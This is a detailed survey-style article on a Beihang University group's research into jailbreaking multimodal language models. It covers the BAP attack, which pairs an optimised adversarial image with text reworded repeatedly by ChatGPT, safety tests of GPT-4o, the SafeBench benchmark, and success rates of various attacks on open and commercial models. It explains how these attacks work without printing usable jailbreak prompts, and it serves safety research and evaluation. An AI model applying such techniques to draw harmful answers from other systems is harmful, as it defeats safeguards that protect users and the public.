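# Xianglong Liu's group on jailbreaking and safety evaluation of multimodal large language models

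## The group, the models it tests and how a jailbreak is measured

A multimodal large language model is a language model that takes images or sound as input as well as text. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that this training should have prevented. In 2024 a group of computer scientists centred on Beihang University in Beijing published three linked studies of how well multimodal models resist jailbreaks and plainly harmful questions.

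Two of the papers appeared in June 2024. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack called the Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt (BAP) and examines whether altering both the picture and the wording of a request works better than altering the picture alone. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies seven existing attacks, including BAP, to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and to the older GPT-4V. *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which followed in October, presents a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. It mainly measures how often 21 models give harmful answers to undisguised requests, as judged by a panel of five language models.

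Journals later published revised versions of two of the papers. BAP appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract lists GPT-4o among the commercial models attacked; the preprint's abstract had named Gemini and ChatGLM. SafeBench appeared in the January issue of the *International Journal of Computer Vision* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026), with tests of 18 openly available models instead of 15.

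Zonghao Ying, Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu and Dacheng Tao worked on all three papers. Ying, the first author of each, is a doctoral student at Beihang. His personal page, *Elwood's website*, lists Tao and Xianglong Liu as his advisers. Aishan Liu, an associate professor at Beihang, completed a PhD in 2021 under Wei Li and Xianglong Liu and spent part of 2020 as a visiting student with Tao, who by 2024 was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Researchers from Fudan University, the National University of Singapore and the University of Science and Technology of China co-wrote one or two of the papers. The same four people were also part of the much larger group that wrote *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition in testing multimodal models.

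The work grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to cause a vision system to make a mistake. Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu and others had earlier designed patches that mislead automatic check-outs and physical objects that disrupt the detection of prohibited items in x-ray scans. BAP's altered picture is also an adversarial example, but it is designed to produce a harmful answer instead of a wrong label.

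### How a vision-language model reads a picture

The models in the BAP paper handle images and text, and Ying and colleagues describe them as three parts in a row. An image encoder $F_v$ turns the picture $x_v$ into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what is in it. A connector $\mathcal{I}$ converts those numbers into the form in which the language model takes in words, and joins them to the user's text $x_t$. The language model $F_t$ then writes its answer $y$ from both:

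$$h_v = F_v(x_v), \qquad y = F_t(\mathcal{I}(h_v, x_t)).$$

The language model in the last position, called the backbone, usually existed earlier as a text-only model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many of these tests, connects the CLIP image encoder to the Vicuna backbone. Its training left the encoder unchanged and updated the connector and the backbone. MiniGPT-4's training updated only the connector.

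Most of the safety training happened earlier, on the backbone, and used text. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) argue in *FigStep* that this leaves the model vulnerable to harmful requests in images. The connector learns to place a picture near words with the same meaning, so the model can interpret the picture, but it hasn't been trained to refuse requests that arrive this way. Their attack writes the forbidden request as text in the image, and it succeeded 82.5% of the time on average against six open models.

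A second possible cause is that further training on pictures and captions, with no examples of refusal, may weaken the backbone's existing habit of refusing. The two explanations are hard to separate in LLaVA-1.5, because this training also changed its backbone. MiniGPT-4's backbone did not change, so any loss of safety there has to come from the new kind of input.

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. Questions about illegal activity succeeded 5% of the time as plain text. The rate rose to 23% when the key phrase was removed from the text and depicted in a generated photograph, and to 79% when the phrase appeared as lettering in an image instead. Most of the rise therefore came from words the model could read, which fits the idea that it understands the request but fails to recognise it as one to refuse. The researchers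 suspected that the part of the model linking vision to language had been trained on data without safety examples, but they measured only the model's answers and did not examine its internal workings.

More direct evidence comes from *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), which compares several open models and finds that the further a model's image embeddings lie from its text embeddings, the more often it answers harmful prompts. The gap opens early in training and persists through later fine-tuning. Narrowing it kept the backbone's safety training effective without extra safety data, which suggests the link is more than a coincidence among a few models. The SafeBench paper adds supporting evidence from the models' answers. When Ying and colleagues compared multimodal models with their own backbones, every one except Yi-VL-6B gave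 harmful answers more often than its backbone did.

### Attacks, access and baselines

Gong and colleagues give a definition of a jailbreak that is worth having in full. Let $Q^*$ be a forbidden request, $Q^{\text{jail}}$ the altered version of it, and $M$ the model. Let $O^r$ be an oracle, an imaginary referee who is never wrong and who returns 1 when an answer gives the asker what the original request wanted. The alteration is a jailbreak if

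$$\Pr[O^r(Q^*, M(Q^{\text{jail}})) = 1] > \Pr[O^r(Q^*, M(Q^*)) = 1].$$

The referee checks the answer against the original request, so a harmful answer unrelated to that request doesn't count as a jailbreak. The attack must also succeed more often than asking the question directly. This second condition is easy to overlook because papers tend to report only the success rate under attack. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 92% of the financial-advice questions with no attack. Their attack raised this to 100%, a gain of eight percentage points.

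Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate how each small change to a picture shifts the answer. In the BAP paper, the white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights but not the training data or the hidden instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Some attackers use white-box access to an open model to prepare an input, then try it on a closed model, hoping that it works there too.

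### Judges and the attack success rate

No infallible referee exists, so researchers use a judge: a rule, a model or a person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of requests for which the judge says yes. In the GPT-4o study Ying and colleagues write it, apart from the factor of 100, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{100}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} J\big(F_\theta(v_i, t_i, a_i)\big),$$

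where $D$ is the set of requests and $|D|$ their number, $F_\theta$ is the model, and $v_i$, $t_i$ and $a_i$ are the image, text and audio of request $i$, any of which may be empty. $J$ is the judge, and returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one.

Everything hangs on $J$. Suppose a model gives ten answers, and two judges read them. The keyword judge counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock phrase of refusal. The content judge asks whether the answer supplies the harmful help requested. (The numbers are invented.)

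| What the model does | Answers | Successes, keyword judge | Successes, content judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a stock apology | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses in other words | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Misunderstands and repeats the question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers in full | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apologises, then answers in full | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **ASR** | | **50%** | **30%** |

Three of the keyword judge's four mistakes here inflate the rate, and the fourth partly offsets them, so the 20-point gap understates how much the two disagree.

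Real gaps between judges can be much larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open text models. One attack, which translates the request into a language with little training data, scored 96.0% with a keyword judge, the highest of the eight, but 2.7%, the lowest, with a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers then read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 of them contained no stock refusal but only translated the request back into English, which gave no help.

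Which judge is stricter depends on the attack, so a reader cannot simply correct for the difference. In the same experiments, a trained classifier gave a different attack, built on nested fiction, a success rate of 0%, while the language model that had judged the translation attack so strictly gave it 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. Human labels are needed to determine that.

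Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges against human labels. On 400 answers, the best judge agreed with the human verdict 92.3% of the time. On a harder set of 330 answers, with stock refusals removed, one popular judge agreed 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the jailbreaks it reported as successful were failures according to the human labels. The two judges that did best both break the decision into steps instead of asking for one overall verdict.

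In the SafeBench paper, Ying and colleagues list the usual ways to judge a model's responses and the faults of each. String matching takes little compute but ignores context. Commercial moderation services mostly detect toxic language, which is only one kind of harm. A classifier trained to detect harmful responses depends on the quality of its training examples, and a strong general model has its own biases and sometimes makes things up. Human judges are the best option, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

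The group's method of judging jailbreaks changed from paper to paper. BAP used ChatGPT with a set of instructions as the judge, and three volunteers checked its verdicts. The GPT-4o study used four automatic judges side by side, and SafeBench introduced the panel of five. ASRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be invalid however large the sample.

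Repeated tries are a common way to raise an attack success rate (ASR) without improving the attack. If an attack has a fixed chance $p$ of working on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, ninety tries give about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no attack applied. When they counted the best of the 100 answers to each request, the ASR was 50% under their language-model judge and 100% under keyword matching. BAP rewrites its text after each failure and tries again, so its rates already include several tries per request.

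### Two datasets called SafeBench

Two different test sets are called SafeBench. Gong and colleagues first used the name in 2023 for a set of 500 harmful questions on ten topics, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The "SafeBench" results in the GPT-4o study of June 2024 refer to that set. Four months later, the Beihang group gave the same name to its own benchmark, which has 2,300 text-image pairs in 23 categories. It is simplest to use SafeBench only for the group's benchmark and to call the older set the FigStep dataset, after the attack it came with.

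MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios. Each question is paired with three different images, for a total of 5,040 pairs. The BAP paper calls the dataset "SafetyBench", while the GPT-4o study uses its proper name. Both papers refer to its built-in attack as "Liu et al.", after Xin Liu, who is neither a member of the Beihang group nor one of its co-authors.

### Publishing an attack

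BAP is a method for getting harmful answers out of models that people use, and the group released the code. In their ethics statement, Ying and colleagues concede that the method "facilitates jailbreak attacks on widely used LVLMs" (large vision-language models), but they argue that publication is justified because full disclosure encourages research on security and defences. The SafeBench paper similarly justifies its collection of harmful questions as material for safety assessment and later attack testing.

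Publishing attacks with working code can also help attackers, since it saves them the hard part. How much this matters depends largely on the target. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it the day after a paper comes out. The GPT-4o study offers some evidence of this. Widely circulated jailbreak templates succeeded 0.0% of the time, and Ying and colleagues infer that OpenAI had learned to recognise them. But nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. The strongest form of BAP needs the weights, so it works best on these models, which are the hardest to fix.

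In computer security, "full disclosure" usually means publishing a flaw without waiting for a fix, but many researchers prefer to warn the vendor first and publish after an agreed delay. The BAP statement does not mention such a warning. Warning the developers of the four commercial models in the preprint would have been little trouble for the group and would have given those developers a head start on a fix. For the open models, a warning would have helped only future versions, and the case for publishing attacks on them depends on whether defenders actually use what they learn.

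## An attack that alters image and text together

Most attacks on vision-language models before BAP focused on the picture. Some hid the request in it as text, and others altered its pixels to make the model more likely to produce harmful content. In the BAP preprint, Ying and colleagues argue that these attacks are limited because the model answers from picture and text combined, so a harmful request in plain words can still trigger a refusal whatever the picture contains. They also point out that a picture made for one topic works poorly for another. When they reused a picture optimised for hate speech on a request about malware, the model answered with hate speech.

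BAP alters the image to make the model more likely to answer requests in general, and alters the text to get it to answer a particular request.

### The two stages

The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph $x_v$ and a short list of sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$ that express willingness to answer without naming any topic. Using the model's weights, the attacker then searches for an altered picture $x_v^*$ that makes the model as likely as possible to produce those sentences:

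$$x_v^* = \arg\max_{x'} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x', \varnothing) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x_v \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a sentence, and $\varnothing$ is an empty text. Leaving the text empty avoids tying the picture to one question, so the same picture can be used for every request. The condition on the right limits the change in each pixel value to a small amount $\epsilon$. Ying and colleagues expect the picture to work because a language model's output tends to be consistent with what came before, and the picture comes before the answer.

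The second stage leaves the picture fixed and changes the words. It needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker first sends the plain request $q$ with the altered picture. If the answer $y^{(i)}$ fails to give what $q$ asked for, a second language model $\mathcal{M}$ (ChatGPT in these tests) reads the request, the latest wording $x_t^{(i)}$ and the answer, works out why the attempt failed, and writes a new version:

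$$x_t^{(i+1)} = \mathcal{M}\big(q,\, x_t^{(i)},\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

The loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

ChatGPT's verdict as judge also determines when the loop ends. If it wrongly accepts an answer, the attack is counted as a success, and each extra round adds another chance of this error. Volunteers checked its verdicts without seeing the altered inputs, which is a useful safeguard, but the preprint does not report how often they disagreed with ChatGPT.

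Stopping at the first success also hides how reliable an input is. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Xu, Wei and colleagues, including Ying, asked MiniGPT-4 for 40 answers to each of a set of harmful inputs. Some inputs never succeeded, some always did, and many fell in between. For one input, they estimated the success rate ten times from five answers each, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 80%. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so BAP's way of counting suits that case, but it is less informative about how often a given picture and wording would work again.

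### What the averages contain

Ying and colleagues ran the white-box tests on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, a third open model with a Vicuna backbone. They took requests from the 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench and added others from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful text requests. Compared with no attack, BAP raised the average ASR from 37.41% to 68.17% on MiniGPT-4, from 42.82% to 79.48% on LLaVA and from 37.99% to 67.52% on InstructBLIP.

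The rate for plain requests is high, at nearly 40%, because of how answers are scored. In three scenarios (legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation), the main test is whether the answer carries a disclaimer or risk warning. An answer without one counts as a jailbreak, even if it is sensible advice about savings that only lacks a recommendation to see a professional. In two others, political lobbying and government decisions, the main test is whether the model avoids political topics.

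On MiniGPT-4, plain requests in these five scenarios succeed 88.8% of the time on average, and BAP raises this only to 92.3%. In the other eight, where the judge looks for illegal or unethical content, BAP raises the rate from 5.3% to 53.1%. The overall average therefore overstates the model's danger and understates the attack's effectiveness. The table gives simple averages of the scenario rates, in per cent. The "best rival" is the attack built into MM-SafetyBench, the stronger of the two attacks that Ying and colleagues compared with BAP.

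| Model | No attack, all 13 | Best rival, all 13 | BAP, all 13 | No attack, 8 | Best rival, 8 | BAP, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.4 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 53.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42.8 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 15.2 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 6.3 | 45.6 | 53.0 |

The abstract reports that BAP beats other methods by 29.03 points on average. The preprint does not show the calculation, but its tables allow a reconstruction. Each of the two rivals appears three times per model: once as designed, with inputs made for each scenario, and twice with a picture made for a single scenario and reused on the rest. Averaging BAP's lead over all six columns and all three models gives 29.03, once one apparent misprint is corrected. (The LLaVA rates for the MM-SafetyBench attack average 73.45%, while the printed average is 69.21%.)

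Two thirds of the headline comparison therefore sets BAP against attacks used in a way their designers didn't intend. Reused images often did worse than no attack. When the rival attacks are used as designed, BAP beats the better one by 20 points on MiniGPT-4, 6 on LLaVA and 4 on InstructBLIP. The LLaVA lead would be 10 points using the printed average.

Testing reuse is still fair, since using one picture for every request saves an attacker a lot of work. But BAP also rewrote its text for each request, while the rivals' reused pictures came with the plain question, so the comparison can't show how much of BAP's advantage comes from the picture. BAP's results are better in the eight scenarios with a clear test of harm, where it leads the better rival by 33, 15 and 7 points on the three models. It looks like a much stronger attack on MiniGPT-4 and a moderately stronger one on the other two.

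### Which half does the work

Ying and colleagues tested the attack on MiniGPT-4 with each stage removed in turn, in three scenarios: illegal activity, physical harm and legal opinion. Removing the text stage lowered ASR by up to 49.5 percentage points. If that drop came in illegal activity, the altered picture alone succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 2% for plain requests. If it came in physical harm, the picture alone succeeded 7% of the time, slightly less often than plain requests. In either case, the picture had little effect without the text stage. Most of the gain from rewording came from the first reworded version.

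Replacing the altered picture with the original photograph of a giant panda also lowered the rate. In a smaller test with 20 requests about two crimes, blank, noisy and panda pictures did worst, pictures of the subject did better, and the optimised picture did best. So the picture helps once the text has been reworded, but the text stage looks more important.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), an outside group, reran BAP on the same three models in *BlueSuffix*. On MM-SafetyBench, with GPT-4o as judge, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 61% on LLaVA and 58% on InstructBLIP. These rates are 6 to 18 points below the original ones, though the judge and the exact set of requests differ. On a separate dataset, RedTeam-2K, BAP raised the success rate on the three models from about 30% with plain requests to about 80%, which is good evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory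 that built it.

The tests of defences also help show how much the image and the text each contribute. One defence adds noise to the image and then removes it, leaving the text unchanged. It cut BAP's success rate to 32% on LLaVA, 23% on MiniGPT-4 and 25% on InstructBLIP. Another defence, which gives the model a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests and doesn't change the image, had a slightly larger effect. Because answers vary so much, some successes might have failed on a second try anyway, but a fall of half or more after cleaning the image suggests that the altered pixels matter on models whose weights the attacker has.

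Neither of the two later benchmarks that might have settled the matter includes BAP. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied one factor at a time. It combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request and five kinds of relevant picture, and presented each instruction either as text or as lettering in an image. Across 16 models, the most and least effective framings differed by over 40 points. Relevant pictures added 8 to 13 points to the rate without a picture, while blank, noisy and nature pictures added at most 2.2. The noise was random, so this result doesn't apply to a picture optimised against a particular model. Overall, the results support the view that wording usually matters more than the picture.

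Wang and colleagues also found that instructions shown as lettering in an image succeeded less often (40.6%) than the same instructions given as text (50.7%). The difference shrank only slightly when they excluded cases where the model had misread the image. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a larger gap, estimating the chance of breaking GPT-4o at 19.1% with text-only prompts and 2.1% with multimodal ones. These results seem at odds with the older finding that lettering in images jailbreaks LLaVA-1.5 most of the time, but the newer models' developers have had time to train them on such images.

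*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks under a stricter rule, which counts an answer only if it is harmful, on topic and reasonably detailed. It describes BAP but does not test it. Two related attacks that also change both image and text scored 62.9% and 37.1% on a larger MiniGPT-4. An image-only attack, the weaker of the two attacks BAP was originally compared with, scored 47.9%. Changing both image and text therefore does not guarantee a better attack, because the result depends on how well each is changed.

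### Models whose weights are secret

An attacker can't optimise a picture directly against a commercial model, so Ying and colleagues optimised theirs on open models and tested them on others. Transfer was fairly stable between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which connect vision to language in a similar way, but weak between LLaVA and either of them. The team then tested Gemini, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot with 50 requests each, drawn from three scenarios. The success rate was on average 22.5 percentage points lower than in transfer between open models. With only 50 requests, the sampling error on one model's rate can reach 14 points in either direction. The abstract of their journal paper adds GPT-4o to the list of targets but gives no success rate for it, and it repeats the 29.03-point margin.

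BAP's image is likely to be less effective when used against other models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models and attacks of the same general type as BAP's first stage, in which one image is meant to work for any request. These images rarely worked on models they were not made for. They transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and differed only in further training. Adversarial text had transferred more easily in earlier research on text-only models.

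BlueSuffix provides a puzzling counterexample. Image-only attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but BAP reached 41% on MM-SafetyBench. BAP's rate was almost the same whichever open model had supplied the image, which suggests that the wording was responsible. Yet cleaning the image cut the rate to below 3%, which suggests that the image was responsible instead. Testing the reworded text with an unaltered image would help to separate the two explanations.

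The most recent rerun covers commercial models that were current in mid-2026. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, generated attacks on six open models with a slightly adapted BAP and other methods, then sent 1,100 examples of each to every target. The BAP rates were:

| Commercial model | BAP success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% |
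| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |

These attacks were ready-made and weren't reworded in response to the commercial model's own refusals, which made this a harder test than the original in one respect. It was easier in another because, as Gallivanone and colleagues warn, modern models seldom comply outright and the team's classifier often detects harmful passages inside longer, partly harmless answers. The main results also don't include a success rate for plain requests, so they don't show how much BAP added.

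BAP was far from the strongest attack in this comparison. CS-DJ, which places harmful text in a crowded image, scored between 66% and 83% on the six commercial models and beat BAP on every one. This does not necessarily contradict MMJailBench, which kept the wording the same and changed only its carrier, whereas attacks like CS-DJ also disguise the request or distract the model from it. Newer models were not reliably safer. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, BAP's rate rose by 36 points, while that of another attack, MML, fell from 56% to 3%.

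### Reception

Later researchers mostly treat BAP as a standard example of an attack on both modalities. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares it with a similar attack and identifies the repeated, reasoned rewording of the text as the main difference, which fits the ablations. The comparison also shows that BAP was not the only attack to alter both image and text.

The most obvious practical objection to BAP is that it needs white-box access. Jia and colleagues class it as a white-box attack and call the black-box setting realistic, since many commercial services reveal only their outputs. Ying and colleagues concede part of this, listing gradient-free ways of making the image as future work, along with a more efficient text stage. The objection is weaker for the text stage, which needs only the model's answers, and does not apply to attacks on open models.

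Jia and colleagues also cite BAP as one of five works whose differing evaluations make attacks hard to compare and hold back progress. The scoring by missing disclaimers supports their criticism. Even with the same judge, the MM-SafetyBench attack may look nearly as good as BAP or far behind it, depending on which scenarios are averaged.

The group justified publishing BAP by arguing that it would help defenders, and defenders have made some use of it. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model on BAP's prompts to write a short protective addition to each request, and combined it with tools that clean the picture and rewrite the text. On RedTeam-2K, which they had not used in training, the full defence cut BAP's success rate on LLaVA from 80% to 7%. When they reran BAP against the defended model, its success rate on MM-SafetyBench rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%. The defence modestly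 reduced the share of harmless requests that LLaVA answered properly, from 81.6% to 78.0%.

### The ATLAS Challenge 2025

The group also helped run a public competition in attacks of this kind, the Adversarial Testing & Large-model Alignment Safety Grand Challenge. Ying and colleagues report that 86 teams registered. In the first phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers gave teams 180 harmful requests from SafeBench, 30 in each of six risk categories. Each team had to turn these into image-text pairs that would draw harmful, on-topic answers from two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. A language model judged the answers, and a team's score was its average ASR.

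The best 20 teams advanced to a second phase, which had new, harder requests and a third model whose identity and internals were hidden. The top score fell from 96.95 to 93.56, and the average on the published leaderboards fell from about 75 to 61. The winner, a team called "You are the challenger", had placed fifteenth in the first phase. If its score is a plain average over the three models, it must have succeeded at least 80% of the time on the hidden one, because perfect results on both open models would have contributed only 66.67 points. The team attributed its improvement to moving part of its attack from the image to the text, which the models understood better.

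## Testing GPT-4o and DeepSeek with existing attacks

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, and Ying and colleagues published their safety test of it the next month. They compared seven existing attacks with plain requests on both GPT-4o and GPT-4V. In March 2025, members of the group similarly evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. Newer models have since replaced all the models in both studies, so their reported rates describe past systems.

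The GPT-4o study used 2,000 harmful text requests from RedTeam-2K and 520 from AdvBench. It also used 2,180 requests paired with pictures, taken from the FigStep dataset and MM-SafetyBench. The team started from these requests and analysed about 8,000 answers.

Five of the attacks changed only the text. One was a set of six jailbreak templates from the internet, whose results the team averaged. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for text that makes a model comply. The team ran these searches on the open model Llama 2, then tried the resulting text on OpenAI's models. PAP rewrites a request using human persuasion techniques. The fifth was the text stage of BAP, without its altered image. The other two attacks, from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, put harmful content in the image, and the team used the ready-made images from those datasets.

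### Four judges for the same answers

Four automatic judges assessed the answers to the text and image requests. A keyword judge searches for stock phrases of refusal, and Llama Guard, a model from Meta, classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other two are ChatGPT, which was given only the answer, and GPT-4o, which was also given the request. The table gives their verdicts on RedTeam-2K, a dataset of harmful but undisguised requests. The rates are in per cent, and the last two columns are simple averages over the dataset's 16 scenarios.

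| Judge | GPT-4V, illegal activity | GPT-4o, illegal activity | GPT-4V, all 16 | GPT-4o, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 5.2 | 6.6 | 33.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama Guard | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT | 71.5 | 18.5 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 9.3 |

The judges' scores for GPT-4V on illegal activity ranged from 0.6% to 71.5%. ChatGPT rated GPT-4V as more harmful than GPT-4o in all 16 scenarios, while the other three judges rated GPT-4o as more harmful on average.

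ChatGPT is probably the one that's wrong. Ying and colleagues noticed that it sometimes counted a bare apology as a successful attack, and their results suggest that this happened often. GPT-4V gave stock refusals most often for illegal activity, fraud, malware and economic harm, the same four scenarios in which ChatGPT reported the most harm.

The keyword judge's list of refusal phrases includes common expressions such as "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that contains one of them counts as a refusal.

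The team relied mainly on the fourth judge for its numbers, reasoning that a judge must see the request to tell whether the answer serves it. That is a good reason, but the judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the two models tested. If it fails to recognise some kind of harm when it answers, it may fail again when it grades the answer. Its instructions were also flawed. They told it to pass an answer only if it was both harmless and related to the request, so a harmless reply on another subject should count as a jailbreak. The study does not compare this judge's grades with human labels.

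### Plain requests and text attacks

The fourth judge rated GPT-4o's answers to plain RedTeam-2K requests as harmful about twice as often as GPT-4V's. GPT-4o's rate was higher in 15 of the 16 scenarios and equal in the other. The largest gap was in physical harm, where the rate was 24.3% for GPT-4o and 9.7% for GPT-4V. Ying and colleagues suggest that training for broad knowledge conflicted with training for safety, but they did not test this explanation.

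On AdvBench the order reversed, and GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4V under nearly every attack and judge. BAP's text stage was the most effective attack, reaching 83.1% on GPT-4V. PAP worked about equally well on both models, at 62.2% on GPT-4V and 62.7% on GPT-4o. GCG and AutoDAN raised GPT-4V's rate of harmful answers by 10 and 14.1 points, a fair result for text computed on a different model. GPT-4o may therefore have been better defended against crafted attacks but worse at refusing plain requests. However, the two comparisons use different datasets, so the choice of questions could explain part of the reversal.

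The circulated templates never succeeded and did worse even than plain requests. The team's guess that OpenAI had learned to recognise them has some independent support. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played popular jailbreak templates to ChatGPT's voice mode and mostly got a short refusal. They got similar refusals when they combined the templates with harmless questions such as one plus one, so the model was presumably reacting to the templates themselves.

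### The voice test

The audio test was much smaller, because OpenAI had not yet opened an audio service to developers and limited the number of requests in its phone app. The team picked ten AdvBench requests in each of four categories: illegal activity, physical harm, fraud and hate speech. It used a text-to-speech program to turn each request, in its original form and in four attack versions, into a total of 200 recordings. The researchers judged the responses themselves. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over the four categories.

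| Version of the request | As text | As speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 0 |
| GCG | 2.5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 5 | 0 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 80 |
| BAP | 90 | 85 |

PAP and BAP use ordinary sentences, which can be read aloud intact, and their spoken rates ranged from 70% to 100% across the categories. Ying and colleagues think GCG and AutoDAN failed because they add symbols that can't be spoken. They also noticed that the app sometimes agreed to help and then asked for details, as a person might. This lowered the spoken rates because the attacks did not continue the conversation.

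These results show that persuasive wording still works when spoken instead of typed, but no attack in any category worked better as speech than as text. They are therefore weak evidence for the abstract's conclusion that audio "opens up new attack vectors".

The test probably did not reach GPT-4o's own audio abilities either. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) announced a model that processes sound directly, but the company at first released only text and image input and text output. Willison's *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (2024) explained that the phone app's older voice mode used a separate program to transcribe speech and then gave the transcript to the language model. In late June, after the study had appeared, OpenAI delayed the new voice mode by at least a month. VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT voice mode* mentions work on detecting and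 refusing certain content as one reason. If the app was still transcribing speech, GPT-4o received ordinary text in both halves of the experiment, so the close scores are unsurprising.

The same problem affects the study by Shen and colleagues, which appeared in May and also used recordings played to the app. In that study, 23.3% of 30 plain questions got harmful answers, compared with 3.3% for the circulated templates and 77.8% for an attack based on fictional storytelling. Three synthetic voices gave identical rates in every scenario, as one would expect if a transcription program had discarded the voice.

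OpenAI later tested the real audio model by a similar method. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that converting existing text safety tests to speech lowered the share of acceptable answers only from 95% to 93%. In a second set of tests, the share was 99% for text and 100% for audio. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they provide little evidence about persuasive attacks, but the results agree with the group's finding that reading a plain request aloud did not get past the safeguards. OpenAI also reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety.

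Later research better supports the idea that audio is a weakness. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) separates tests that read text attacks aloud from tests that change properties of the sound, such as pitch, accent or emotion. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) found that changing such properties raised attack success on GPT-4o's audio version by less than 1.7%. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports a bigger effect on GPT-4o's real-time voice model, where one text attack succeeded 44.4% of the time and a spoken version designed for audio succeeded 57.9% of the time. On Qwen2.5-Omni, speech did slightly worse than text.

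*JALMBench* (2025) covers more models and finds that audio attacks usually succeed more often than text attacks. PAP's success rate exceeded 90% on most of the models in both text and audio. GPT-4o's audio version resisted most attacks, but not audio optimised against it. Speech can therefore add risk, but the clearest cases involve attacks designed for audio, which the group did not try. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest studying tone and emotion in later work. OpenAI has since replaced this generation of voice models too, with a pair released in July 2026, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

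### Image attacks that "largely" failed

The study's third main claim is that existing image attacks are "largely ineffective" against both models. The table compares plain text requests with the image attacks, all scored by the fourth judge. The MM-SafetyBench averages exclude the five scenarios about professional advice and politics, where plain text requests already score at least 96% because of how that dataset defines a failure.

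| Dataset | Model | Plain text, % | Image attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep dataset, 10 scenarios | GPT-4V | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| FigStep dataset, 10 scenarios | GPT-4o | 16.2 | 24.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, 8 scenarios | GPT-4V | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, 8 scenarios | GPT-4o | 24.3 | 19.7 |

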